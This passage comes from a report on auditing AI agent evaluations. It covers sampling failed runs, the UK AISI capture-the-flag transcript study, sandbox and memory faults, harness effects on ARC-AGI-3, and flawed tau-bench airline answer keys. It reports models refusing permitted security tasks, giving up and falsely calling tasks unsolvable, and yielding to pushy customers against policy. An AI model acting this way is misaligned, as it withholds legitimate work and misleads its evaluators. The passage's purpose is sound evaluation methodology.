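Suppose 80 of the 400 failures are spurious, and the warning signs flag 100 runs, of which 60 are spurious. A reviewer who reads those 100 and applies the 60% rate to all 400 failures will estimate 240 spurious failures, three times the true number. Reading more flagged runs doesn't fix this, because the reviewer chose them as likely to be spurious. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if the signs mostly flag long runs in which the agent got lost and miss short ones with a wrong answer key.

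The 84% that Truong and colleagues report is precision, the share of flags that are correct, so for the same reason it does not mean that most of that benchmark is bad. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests agents on many benchmarks, likewise describes reading a sample of flagged logs to check the precision of its automatic labels. Reading flagged logs can catch false alarms, but someone has to read unflagged logs to find out how many problems the tool missed.

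The two approaches combine well. The reviewer reads all 100 flagged runs and finds the 60 spurious ones, then reads a random 50 of the other 300 and finds, say, 3. That is 6%, which implies about 18 spurious failures among the 300, with a range of 6 to 49. The total is about 78, with a range of 66 to 109. Reading 150 random failures would have given a similar range (roughly 58 to 108) but turned up about 30 faults to fix instead of 63.

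Dubois and colleagues advise reading extra transcripts from rare but important categories. Reviewers who do this have to apply the same correction, weighting each group by its real size before drawing conclusions about the full set of transcripts.

### Reading one failed run

Dubois and colleagues suggest reviewing more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some, or the five turns on either side of an interesting moment. But deciding whether a particular failure is spurious takes more care.

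The reviewer first works out what the agent saw, which may be less than the transcript contains. In UK AISI's set-up, the scaffold passed the agent's earlier messages back to it at each step, but not its earlier private reasoning. A reviewer who reads a good idea in the reasoning at step 10 may wonder why the agent ignored it at step 40, without realising that the agent could no longer see that reasoning.

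Agents can also see information they weren't meant to see. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that the worked examples in one τ-bench scaffold's prompt were actual tasks from the benchmark, and removed that scaffold from its analysis.

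The reviewer next looks for the step where the agent left a workable path. Dubois and colleagues call this the "critical juncture", the point of departure from a known solution, and suggest asking a language model to find it. Agents recover from many of their mistakes, so the critical juncture often isn't the first one. One way to locate it is to ask, after each step, whether a competent person who took over with the same files and the remaining budget could still finish the task. The critical juncture is the first step after which they couldn't.

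Then the reviewer asks whether the agent had the information and tools it needed at that point. UK AISI gives an invented but representative task in which the agent must get the flag from a service running on another machine. The service's source code is in `/opt/service.py`. An agent might spend 200 messages guessing inputs and run out of tokens, and the transcript could end with the same useless guesses for three different reasons. If the file was there and the agent never opened it, the agent is at fault. If the agent tried to open the file and got "No such file", the sandbox is at fault. If the agent opened the file but the scaffold cut off the output before the vulnerable function, the scaffold is at fault.

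For the airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues turned this kind of question into a procedure of five steps:

1. Check that the grader marked the run as a failure.
2. Check whether the agent followed the airline's written policy. If it clearly broke a rule, the failure is the agent's. If the policy is ambiguous, give the agent the benefit of the doubt.
3. Check whether it did what the customer asked. If it ignored a core request, the failure is again the agent's.
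4. Look for a fault in the benchmark: an answer key that contradicts the policy, an answer key that contradicts what the database returned, or a request with several reasonable readings of which the key accepts one.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent passed steps 2 and 3 and a fault from step 4 best explains the failure.

The order is a sensible precaution because it makes it hard for evaluators who want a higher score to excuse a bad run. However, if an agent breaks a rule on a task whose answer key is wrong, the procedure stops at step 2 and the reviewer never checks the key, even though no agent could have passed. A reviewer who wants to know whether the task is sound should read failures by several agents, or check the key anyway.

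Finally, the reviewer compares the run with one that worked. If another agent passed the same task in the same set-up, the necessary information was probably available, unless that agent took a shortcut or the fault is intermittent. If no agent has passed, the reviewer needs a reference solution, a known answer that passes all the graders. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work. Running it in the same sandbox as the agent is better still, because a test on the author's laptop could miss a package that the sandbox lacks. Departing from the reference solution isn't necessarily a mistake. Anthropic notes that agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't think of.

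Anthropic's standard is that failures "should seem fair", meaning that it is clear what the agent got wrong and why. However, two reviewers may disagree about what is fair. Anthropic lists time, reviewer fatigue and patchy coverage among the drawbacks of reading transcripts by hand.

### UK AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI combined reading with counting in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025). It gave nine models 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, from novice to expert level, with ten attempts at each task. The models came from two developers, and the study numbers each developer's models from oldest to newest, as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5.

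Each agent had a command line, Python, two tools for taking programs apart and a tool for submitting the flag. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The agent could submit any number of wrong flags. If the model wrote a message without calling a tool, the scaffold told it to continue.

The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether figures like these reflected what the models could do.

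They began by reading failed transcripts from ten tasks. B4 and B5 sometimes refused outright. A1, B2 and B3 would try for a while and then stop engaging, for example by calling the task impossible, asking the user for help or writing summaries without doing anything further. A4 kept switching between approaches, and B1 got stuck repeating itself.

The researchers then measured the length of all the transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and the shorter ones tended to be successes. None was so short that the model must have guessed the flag immediately. But about 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals into the flag-submission tool. The scaffold treated each one as a wrong answer and didn't limit submissions, so the exchange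 could go on for hundreds of messages.

B4 called the submit tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of 85 per attempt. If each refusal took up three messages (the refusal, the tool's reply and a prompt to try again), an 800-message transcript would hold about 267 refusals, and 213 such transcripts would hold about 57,000, close to the total number of calls.

Judged by length alone, these runs would have looked like long, determined efforts. The share of a model's messages that included a tool call would not have revealed the problem either. The instructions called for a tool call in every message, so the ideal rate was about 100%. B1, B2 and B3 were below 75%, and UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports that two agents were below 50%. B4 was the only model from developer B that complied fully, because refusing through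 the submit tool counted as a tool call. The researchers had already noticed these refusals when they read B4's transcripts, and the count of submit calls confirmed them.

Very few tool calls failed because the scaffold couldn't parse them, so faulty formatting did not cause the low rates. A3 and A4 used few reasoning tokens even though the researchers had set their reasoning to "high", so that setting did not seem to work as intended. This may have lowered their scores, but the study didn't test whether it did.

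### Measuring refusals and resignation

Some models gave up on tasks in long messages. After failing to reverse-engineer a program, A1 wrote a message that began "My dearest friend" and said it could not continue without access to the program's files. B2 thanked the user for taking part and said goodbye. To see how often this happened, the researchers plotted message length and tool use on ten tasks that no model had solved. A1, B2 and B3 wrote more long messages as a task went on, and the tool calls tended to stop where those messages appeared.

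The researchers finished with targeted checks. A text search found "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's. (The shorter account attributes the 10% and the 30% to two different agents and leaves out B4's refusals.) The researchers also had a language model check individual messages from a subset of the tasks. In 20% to 60% of their messages, B1, B2 and B3 said the task was unsolvable as given, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever did.

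These percentages measure different things. The text search counts transcripts in which a phrase appears at least once, so it would include a transcript in which the model refused once and then solved the task. The language model's figures are percentages of messages. B5 can therefore have refusals in a tenth of its transcripts and almost none in the messages the second check covered.

Text searches also miss refusals that don't contain the search terms. Dubois and colleagues found a few refusals by searching their Cybench transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but when they read the transcripts, they saw that other agents had clearly refused without using any of these words. They switched to classifying transcripts into four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task, and a persistent refusal.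 They later widened the indirect category to include agents that abandon a task and claim that it can't be solved.

That last change is risky because the agent is sometimes right. Some of these agents had blamed the container they were working in. A1's complaint about missing files might also have been either an excuse or an accurate bug report, and the quoted message isn't enough to tell which. A reviewer should check whether the files were there before counting such a run as a refusal.

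UK AISI acknowledges the study's limits. The manual review had no fixed protocol and no sampling plan that would have put bounds on how common each problem was. The language model checked only some of the transcripts, one message at a time, without seeing tool calls or private reasoning, and the researchers only spot-checked its answers. They also didn't rerun anything, so the study doesn't show which problems a different prompt would have fixed or how many more tasks the models would have solved.

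### Why dividing by the engaged share is not safe

If B4 didn't try in 30% of its attempts, dividing its pass rate by the remaining 70% gives its pass rate on the attempts where it did try. For example, a model that passes 28% of all attempts and refuses 30% passes 40% of the attempts it engages with. Using that 40% to estimate what the model would score if it never refused assumes that the refused attempts were just as easy for it as the others.

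There is no reason to expect that. A model may be more likely to refuse the advanced attacks, which look more dangerous. If it would have passed only 10% of the refused attempts, its true rate is 31%. If it mostly refuses simple tasks with alarming descriptions and would have passed 80% of them, its true rate is 52%. From the data alone, we can conclude only that the true rate is between 28% and 58%.

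In the study, B4 almost never used the command line or Python on seven of the ten tasks that no model solved, a much higher share than its 30% overall. This could mean that B4 refused hard tasks more often, in which case dividing would overcorrect. But ten tasks is a very small sample, and part of the difference is automatic because every attempt that B4 refused throughout was a failure.

Dividing makes even less sense for the figure that UK AISI reported, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model refuses 30% of attempts at random and has a 30% chance of solving any task when it doesn't refuse. Its chance per attempt is 21%, but with ten attempts it still solves about 91% of the tasks, compared with 97% if it never refused. Dividing 91% by 0.7 gives 130%, but a share of tasks can't exceed 100%.

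Excluding soft refusals can inflate an agent's score, because agents often give up when they are already failing. For example, an agent might solve 40% of its tasks and give up on the rest after an honest try. If the evaluator excludes the rest as tasks the agent didn't engage with, the agent's corrected score is 100%.

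## Faults in tools, sandboxes, scaffolds and resource limits

Agents frequently encounter broken tools and often solve the task anyway. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for known problems. On two of them, SciCode (writing scientific code) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research), almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. An error message in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the error caused the failure.

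The researchers also found a crashed browser, an unavailable file, a missing code library or a similar barrier in about 40% of failed runs. Some of these failures may not be spurious, because an agent can get past a barrier and then fail for another reason. To find out whether a barrier caused a failure, evaluators have to remove it and run the task again, or at least reproduce the fault without the agent.

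### Isolating a fault

Evaluators can test for a fault in four main ways, depending on what the transcript looks like. They can run the reference solution in the agent's sandbox, replay one of the agent's commands by hand, swap the model or the scaffold while keeping everything else the same, or raise one limit at a time.

| Fault | What the transcript shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed sandbox | Every command returns a connection error, or the tool results stop | Run the reference solution many times in fresh sandboxes |
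| Missing package | "command not found" or "No module named…" | Replay the command, install the package and rerun |
| Blocked network | "Could not resolve host", or downloads that hang | Replay the download inside and outside the sandbox |
| Rate limit or slow model service | Error 429 (too many requests), or long gaps before the model's replies | Run fewer agents at once |
| Time limit too short | The run stops while the agent is still making progress | Raise only the time limit |
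| Too little memory | "Killed" or exit code 137, often during an installation | Raise only the memory limit |
| Truncated instructions | The task text breaks off, or the agent asks for details that the dataset contains | Compare the text the model received with the original |
| Malformed tool output | Empty, garbled or cut-off results | Replay the command and compare the raw output |
| Conflicting prompts | Sensible work in the wrong format | Remove one instruction at a time and rerun |
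| Scaffold unsuited to a new model | Tool requests that the scaffold can't read | Try the new model in another scaffold, and an older model in this one |

These tests can also mislead. A reference solution usually does only what is necessary, so it may pass in a sandbox that is too small for an agent whose approach is valid but needs more resources. A command replayed the next day may work because a network outage has ended, or fail because the agent had changed some files before first running it. Replaying commands from a saved copy of the sandbox is safest.

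A successful rerun after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software. When they scored an agent from a single run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. That variation could easily hide a three-point gain from a fix, so evaluators need several runs with the fix and several without it.

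### Missing packages and blocked networks

A simple fault, missing programs, had a large effect in a test by the research group Transluce. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes running GPT-4o on 79 capture-the-flag tasks from InterCode, a benchmark of basic computer security skills. The agent tried each task five times and solved 68.6% overall. The researchers used Docent, their transcript-search tool, to group the reasons the agent got stuck, and saw that it often called programs that weren't installed.

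The score rose to 78% after 14 packages were installed, including a program for extracting data hidden in images and a cryptography library. That is about 37 more passes in 395 runs. The increase is roughly three times the standard error for two sets of runs on the same tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Meng and colleagues credit the whole 9.4-point improvement to the packages, but they turned on network access at the same time. At least one task needed it, because the agent had to download a program. The improvement is therefore the combined effect of two repairs. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed one set of runs with only the packages and another with only network access.

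The agent failed eleven tasks in all five tries. Two of them required it to look at an image, which the scaffold didn't allow, although GPT-4o can read images. When the researchers typed out the contents of one image, the agent solved that task.

The agent solved several other tasks after the researchers gave it hints. By METR's definition, its original failures on such tasks are generally real, but one case is less clear. The agent kept writing Python code that relied on variables from its earlier calls, although the prompt warned that each call started fresh. It solved the task after the researchers corrected its code three times. A Python tool that kept variables between calls would prevent the same mistake on any task, so this failure looks spurious despite the clear warning.

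Evaluators can repair a benchmark like this without allowing internet access. The Inspect Evals version of *InterCode*, built for the Inspect framework, now includes extra packages commonly used to solve the tasks and leaves out 22 tasks that need the internet.

Giving agents internet access can expose the solutions to their tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, describes SWE-bench Verified runs in which evaluators gave agents internet access so that they could install the packages they needed. The agents could also look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix, in which the developers had already fixed the bug. A local copy of the package library would let agents install packages without access to the rest of the web.

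### Memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the most careful test of resource limits. Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, and noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

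The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. A container system has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a host that let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

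Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings with the same Claude model, the same scaffold and the same tasks. It reports these results for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
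| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources removed almost two thirds of the infrastructure errors but hardly changed the score. Anthropic found that most of the runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on its way to a correct solution. Raising resources further cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. More than half of that gain must have come from runs that had not ended in an infrastructure error at triple resources.

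The extra memory let agents use approaches that had previously run out of memory. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network. Some AI models start by installing a large set of Python data science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Both approaches are valid, but only the second can pass under a tight memory limit.

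Anthropic concludes that extra resources fix spurious failures up to about three times the recommended amount, but beyond that they change what the benchmark measures. It advises evaluators to set the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes in usage but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

This rule is practical for a public leaderboard, but it doesn't settle which failures are spurious. A two-point difference "within noise" could still be a small real gain. The right ceiling also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a failure that disappears at five times the recommended memory is also spurious, because an attacker can rent a computer with more memory.

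Anthropic's finding is also a reason not to simply discard crashed runs. Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs and 58 crash. Dropping the crashes raises the score from 60% to 63.7%. But if most of those 58 runs would have failed anyway, the true score is close to 60%. Dropping them is safe only if the crashes are unrelated to what the agent was doing, which might be true of a power cut but not of a memory limit.

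The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, and agents with five times as much memory scored only 1.54 points higher. Even if each setting had all 2,270 runs, chance could produce a gap of about a point, so this is weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench result. Anthropic suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

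### Time and token limits

Terminal-Bench later adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed and then looked for lower settings that didn't affect the scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models now rarely or never reach.

Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception because it sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its cap on output tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows the model 128,000 output tokens, which they say might have helped. Some of Sonnet 5's failures may therefore come from the configuration and others from the model's tendency to write too much. Rerunning the affected tasks with that setting on would separate the two causes.

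The clock also usually keeps running while the agent waits for the model's host to respond, so an agent that spends three hours of a four-hour limit in a queue has only one hour to work on the task. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service was slower when more people were using it, but it didn't measure the effect. Evaluators can check the timestamps to see how much of a timed-out run the agent spent waiting.

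### What an intermittent crash does to each metric

Some faults appear in only a fraction of runs. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ when nothing goes wrong, and each run has an independent chance $q$ of crashing. The three measures become:

$$\text{pass rate}=p(1-q)\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\bigl(1-p(1-q)\bigr)^k\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=p^k(1-q)^k$$

For a task that the agent always solves, with a 5% chance of a crash and five runs, the results are:

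| Fault | Pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each run crashes independently 5% of the time | 95% | Almost exactly 100% | 77% |
| All five runs crash together 5% of the time | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Independent crashes in 5% of runs multiply pass^5 (the chance that all five runs succeed) by $0.95^5$, or 0.77, however good the agent is. They barely change pass@5 (the chance that at least one run succeeds). Even on a task the agent solves half the time, pass@5 falls only from 96.9% to 96.0%. An evaluator who reports only pass@5 could therefore miss the fault.

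The last row of the table shows a shared fault, such as a server that is down during all five runs of a task. The average pass rate is the same as with independent crashes, but extra attempts no longer help. Spreading the runs over several days makes it less likely that one outage hits all of them.

A few clean repeats can't rule out an intermittent fault. If 5% of runs crash, five runs will all finish without a crash 77% of the time, and an evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. That many agent runs could be expensive, but repeating the reference solution 59 times is usually cheap because it doesn't need a model. However, these repeats will only catch crashes that don't depend on how the agent behaves.

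### Prompts and scaffolds that don't fit the model

Scaffold faults are harder to see than a missing package because the agent may receive no error message. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a case in which the benchmark's prompt and the scaffold's prompt contradicted each other. AssistantBench, which tests agents on web research, instructs the agent to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. The scaffold instructed the agent to return an answer anyway and to report failure by setting a separate field to "false". Some models explained in the answer field why they had given up. The grader graded these explanations as answers, which lowered the models' accuracy and precision (the share of their answers that were correct).

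AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess. This lowered the accuracy of some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but returned nothing because it wasn't sure it had enough. The instructions don't conflict here, and removing the warning could lead other models to guess more. In METR's terms, this is closer to a tradeoff failure than a spurious one.

The wording of an error message can affect whether a model refuses a task. Meng and colleagues examined a run from AgentHarm, the benchmark whose error messages revealed that it was a test. Claude tried to open a missing file, received an error containing "benchmark/harmful_tools", and then refused to plagiarise a short story. When the researchers shortened this text to "tools" and resumed the run, Claude no longer refused. The file was still missing, so the wording apparently made the difference. One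 transcript is very little evidence, but the test changed only the suspected cause, so it is easier to interpret than a full rerun.

A scaffold can also stop working when a new model comes out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that several scaffolds broke because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini no longer accepted a setting that the scaffolds always sent. A widely used library for connecting to models at first didn't support reasoning for GPT-5. Some hosts replaced a model with another version under the same name without telling anyone. This is especially hard to spot because every request still succeeds. Evaluators can rerun a small fixed set of tasks from time to time and investigate if the scores suddenly change.

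To test whether a scaffold suits a model, evaluators need at least two models and two scaffolds. If a new model fails in the first scaffold but works in the second, and an older model works in both, the problem is probably the combination of the new model and the first scaffold. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* results for one web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Comparing the models in only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent program.

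### Bugs that need a particular reply

Swapping components doesn't always work, because some bugs appear only when the model writes a particular kind of reply and the scaffold handles it badly. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* describes a case from OpenAI's Codex in which the main agent delegated part of its work to a sub-agent. The scaffold copied the main agent's conversation into the sub-agent's context and added an instruction to treat the next message as its own task. The sub-agent didn't follow the instruction. It acted as if it were the main agent and started more sub-agents, which did the same.

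The researchers collected 32,373 issue reports from four open-source projects and filtered them for bugs that involved a model call and had enough discussion to analyse. They judged that 255 of the remaining 3,037 (8.4%) depended on a specific reply from the model. This is a share of these bug reports, not of agent runs, so it doesn't show how often such bugs spoil an evaluation. Users also have to notice a bug before they can report it, and many of these bugs produced a plausible but wrong result with no error message.

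The researchers found these bugs hard to reproduce because the model may not write the same reply again. If the transcript contains the model's exact output, evaluators can feed that reply back into the scaffold without calling the model. If the scaffold mishandles it every time, developers can fix the code and test the fix on the same reply, even if they disagree about whether the model should have written it.

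### How a fault can favour one model

A fault in the scaffold or harness can exaggerate a newer model's improvement. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, recounts an example from a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic's technical staff. Buleandra was testing models on data analysis, and a newer model scored nine points higher than its predecessor. He compared their transcripts before reporting the result. The newer model tended to use LIMIT to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the lead disappeared.

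Arize's account is second-hand and doesn't explain what the defect was or how much of the lead remained. The harness may have been unable to handle large query results. In that case, the newer model's passes would be valid and the older model's failures would be the false results. A reviewer who read only the newer model's transcripts might have missed them. A quick test would be to add LIMIT to the older model's failed queries and replay them.

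Other repairs leave the ranking almost unchanged. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The defects it describes include environments that had stopped working properly because outside software had changed since the benchmark's release. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Even with a correlation that high, neighbouring agents could still have swapped places, which matters to someone choosing between them.

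### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out, shows how much can depend on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ("Harness" here means mainly the scaffold.)

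With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse its earlier work.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already argued that this kind of change is a repair. The company said it was puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored low despite having solved open problems in mathematics. Keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled OpenAI's scores. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

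There is a good case for OpenAI's view. Both settings are useful for long tasks in general, and neither contains a hint about the puzzles, so the failures they remove fit METR's definition of spurious. Astra's higher-scoring run, with the Provider Adapter, also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

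However, deciding what to write down may be part of the skill the Standard harness tests. An exam taken with one page of notes tests different skills from the same exam taken with the whole textbook. The Provider Adapter also relies on memory features designed by the model's own company, so its score reflects both the model and those features.

The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do, because 62.7% clearly underestimates it. For a comparison between models, both scores have to come from the same harness. TNW reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement. Running both models on both harnesses would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

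Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Before treating the difference as a repair, someone would have to check that the harness contains nothing tailored to these games. Running it on new games would be a good test.

The Provider Adapter also makes transcript review harder. ARC Prize describes the reasoning the adapter preserves as "opaque", meaning the model can use it but outsiders can't read it. If Astra makes a strange move in one of these runs, reviewers can't fully reconstruct what the model was working from, so they may not be able to tell whether it misunderstood the game or lost information in compaction.

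## Ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys

An agent can submit a sensible answer and still fail a task because the instructions were ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. The tools, sandbox and scaffold all work, so the transcript contains no crash or error message. A reviewer has to compare the agent's work with the instructions and the key to find the fault.

In the simplest case, an instruction has several reasonable readings but the answer key accepts only one, as with the unspecified payment method mentioned earlier. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon paper on making agents more reliable, found that this problem was still present in the released τ-bench, where a customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file.

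A key can also contradict the stated rules. Anthropic describes METR tasks where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. In other tasks, the key contradicts the data. In one τ-bench task, a passenger's date of birth in the key differs from the one the agent gets from its tools.

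The people who wrote or tested the task may know something the agent doesn't. In Anthropic's example from Terminal-Bench, the agent has to write a script, and the tests look for it at a file path that the instructions never mention. A human tester who has seen the tests, or can ask the author, may not notice that the path is missing.

A task can leave out details and still be fair. OpenAI calls a coding task underspecified if hidden tests enforce requirements that the prompt leaves out and that nobody could reasonably infer from it. Most disagreements are about which requirements someone could reasonably infer.

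### The airline audit

The best-documented audit of this kind covers the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing reservations. It may have to refuse a request the policy doesn't allow, such as changing a basic economy ticket, and offer to cancel and rebook instead. Grading works as in the retail tasks.

The agent can't see the simulated customer's instructions, so it can't tell when the customer makes a different choice from the one the answer key is based on.

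Kirgis and colleagues had two language models apply the five-step rubric described earlier to failed runs by 13 models. The two models received the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and had to cite evidence from the transcript for each verdict. The researchers then checked every task by hand. Of the 25 tasks they judged flawed, nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

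Task 16's answer key conflicts with the airline's policy, which allows an agent to compensate a customer for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation. This customer wants to do neither, but according to Cuadron and colleagues, the key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

In five of the nine policy conflicts, the answer key requires the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy forbids cancelling. Keys like these can reward an agent for giving in to a pushy customer. On the sound tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a customer talk it into breaking the policy, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. A key that requires a forbidden cancellation would favour GPT-4 Turbo.

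Task 32's instructions don't specify how the customer wants to pay. In three of the other ambiguous tasks, the simulated customer departs from the intended scenario by booking a new flight, mixing up the direction of a flight, or canceling a reservation when it was supposed to ask for a certificate. The agent can handle these conversations well and still end up with the wrong database.

Task 9 contains a data error. The customer wants to use several certificates, but the policy allows only one per reservation, so the agent has to split the trip into separate bookings. The instructions name the passengers as Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, but the answer key lists tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, so an agent that books the passengers named in the instructions fails.

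The last category also includes a tool that changes the price of a cabin upgrade but not the cabin, and two tasks in which the grader rejects correct actions because the data types don't match.

### Why the score doubled

When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the 25 flawed tasks and recalculated pass^5, the average across the 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They say the original benchmark under-elicited the agents' capability by about half.

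The agents didn't do anything differently, because this was a new calculation from the same runs. Multiplying each score by the number of tasks shows what happened:

$$0.208\times 50 = 10.4 \qquad\qquad 0.400\times 25 = 10.0$$

The average agent reliably passed about ten tasks with or without the flawed ones. The score doubled because dropping the flawed tasks halved the number of tasks but removed only 0.4 of a task from the average agent's total. The pass^5 on the flawed tasks was 1.6%. If each agent had exactly five runs per task, that means all five runs passed in 5 of the 325 combinations of agent and flawed task.

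The evidence that these tasks were broken, and not just very hard, comes from comparing the keys with the policy and the database.

The 40% is a good estimate for all 50 tasks only if the flawed ones, once repaired, would be as hard as the rest. The score would be 20% if the agents failed all the repaired tasks and 70% if they passed all of them every time. Kirgis and colleagues also found some of the flawed tasks by looking for low scores, and dropping tasks chosen that way tends to raise the result.

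Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead. They corrected the keys, added detail to the instructions and tested three models on both versions. Their scores are ordinary pass rates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place on the original tasks to first on the repaired ones. With 150 runs per score, the six-point spread on the original tasks could easily be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3-Thinking on the repaired tasks. Someone using the original scores to choose between those two models would have learned nothing useful, or slightly preferred the wrong one.

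*SABER* doesn't explain why GPT-5 gained the most. GPT-5 may follow the policy more strictly than the other models, and so fail more often when the answer key violates it. Some of the improvement could also come from the longer instructions, which may have made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

### How far two audits agree

Kirgis and colleagues learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing their own, so the comparison shows whether two teams working separately find the same faults. They gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks:

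| | Cuadron and colleagues: flawed | Cuadron and colleagues: not flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Kirgis and colleagues: flawed** | 20 | 5 |
| **Kirgis and colleagues: not flawed** | 4 | 21 |

That is 82% agreement, but some of it would happen by chance. One team flagged 50% of the tasks and the other 48%, so if both had flagged tasks at random, they would still have agreed on half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two teams achieved:

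$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.82-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.64$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. With only 50 tasks, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.85. (The two language models, using the same rubric, flagged 33 and 35 tasks, noticeably more than either team.)

At least one of the nine disagreements is probably an oversight by the Amazon team rather than a difference of opinion. Kirgis and colleagues list tasks 45 and 46 as having the same fault, a certificate issued without a change or cancellation, but the Amazon team flagged only task 46.

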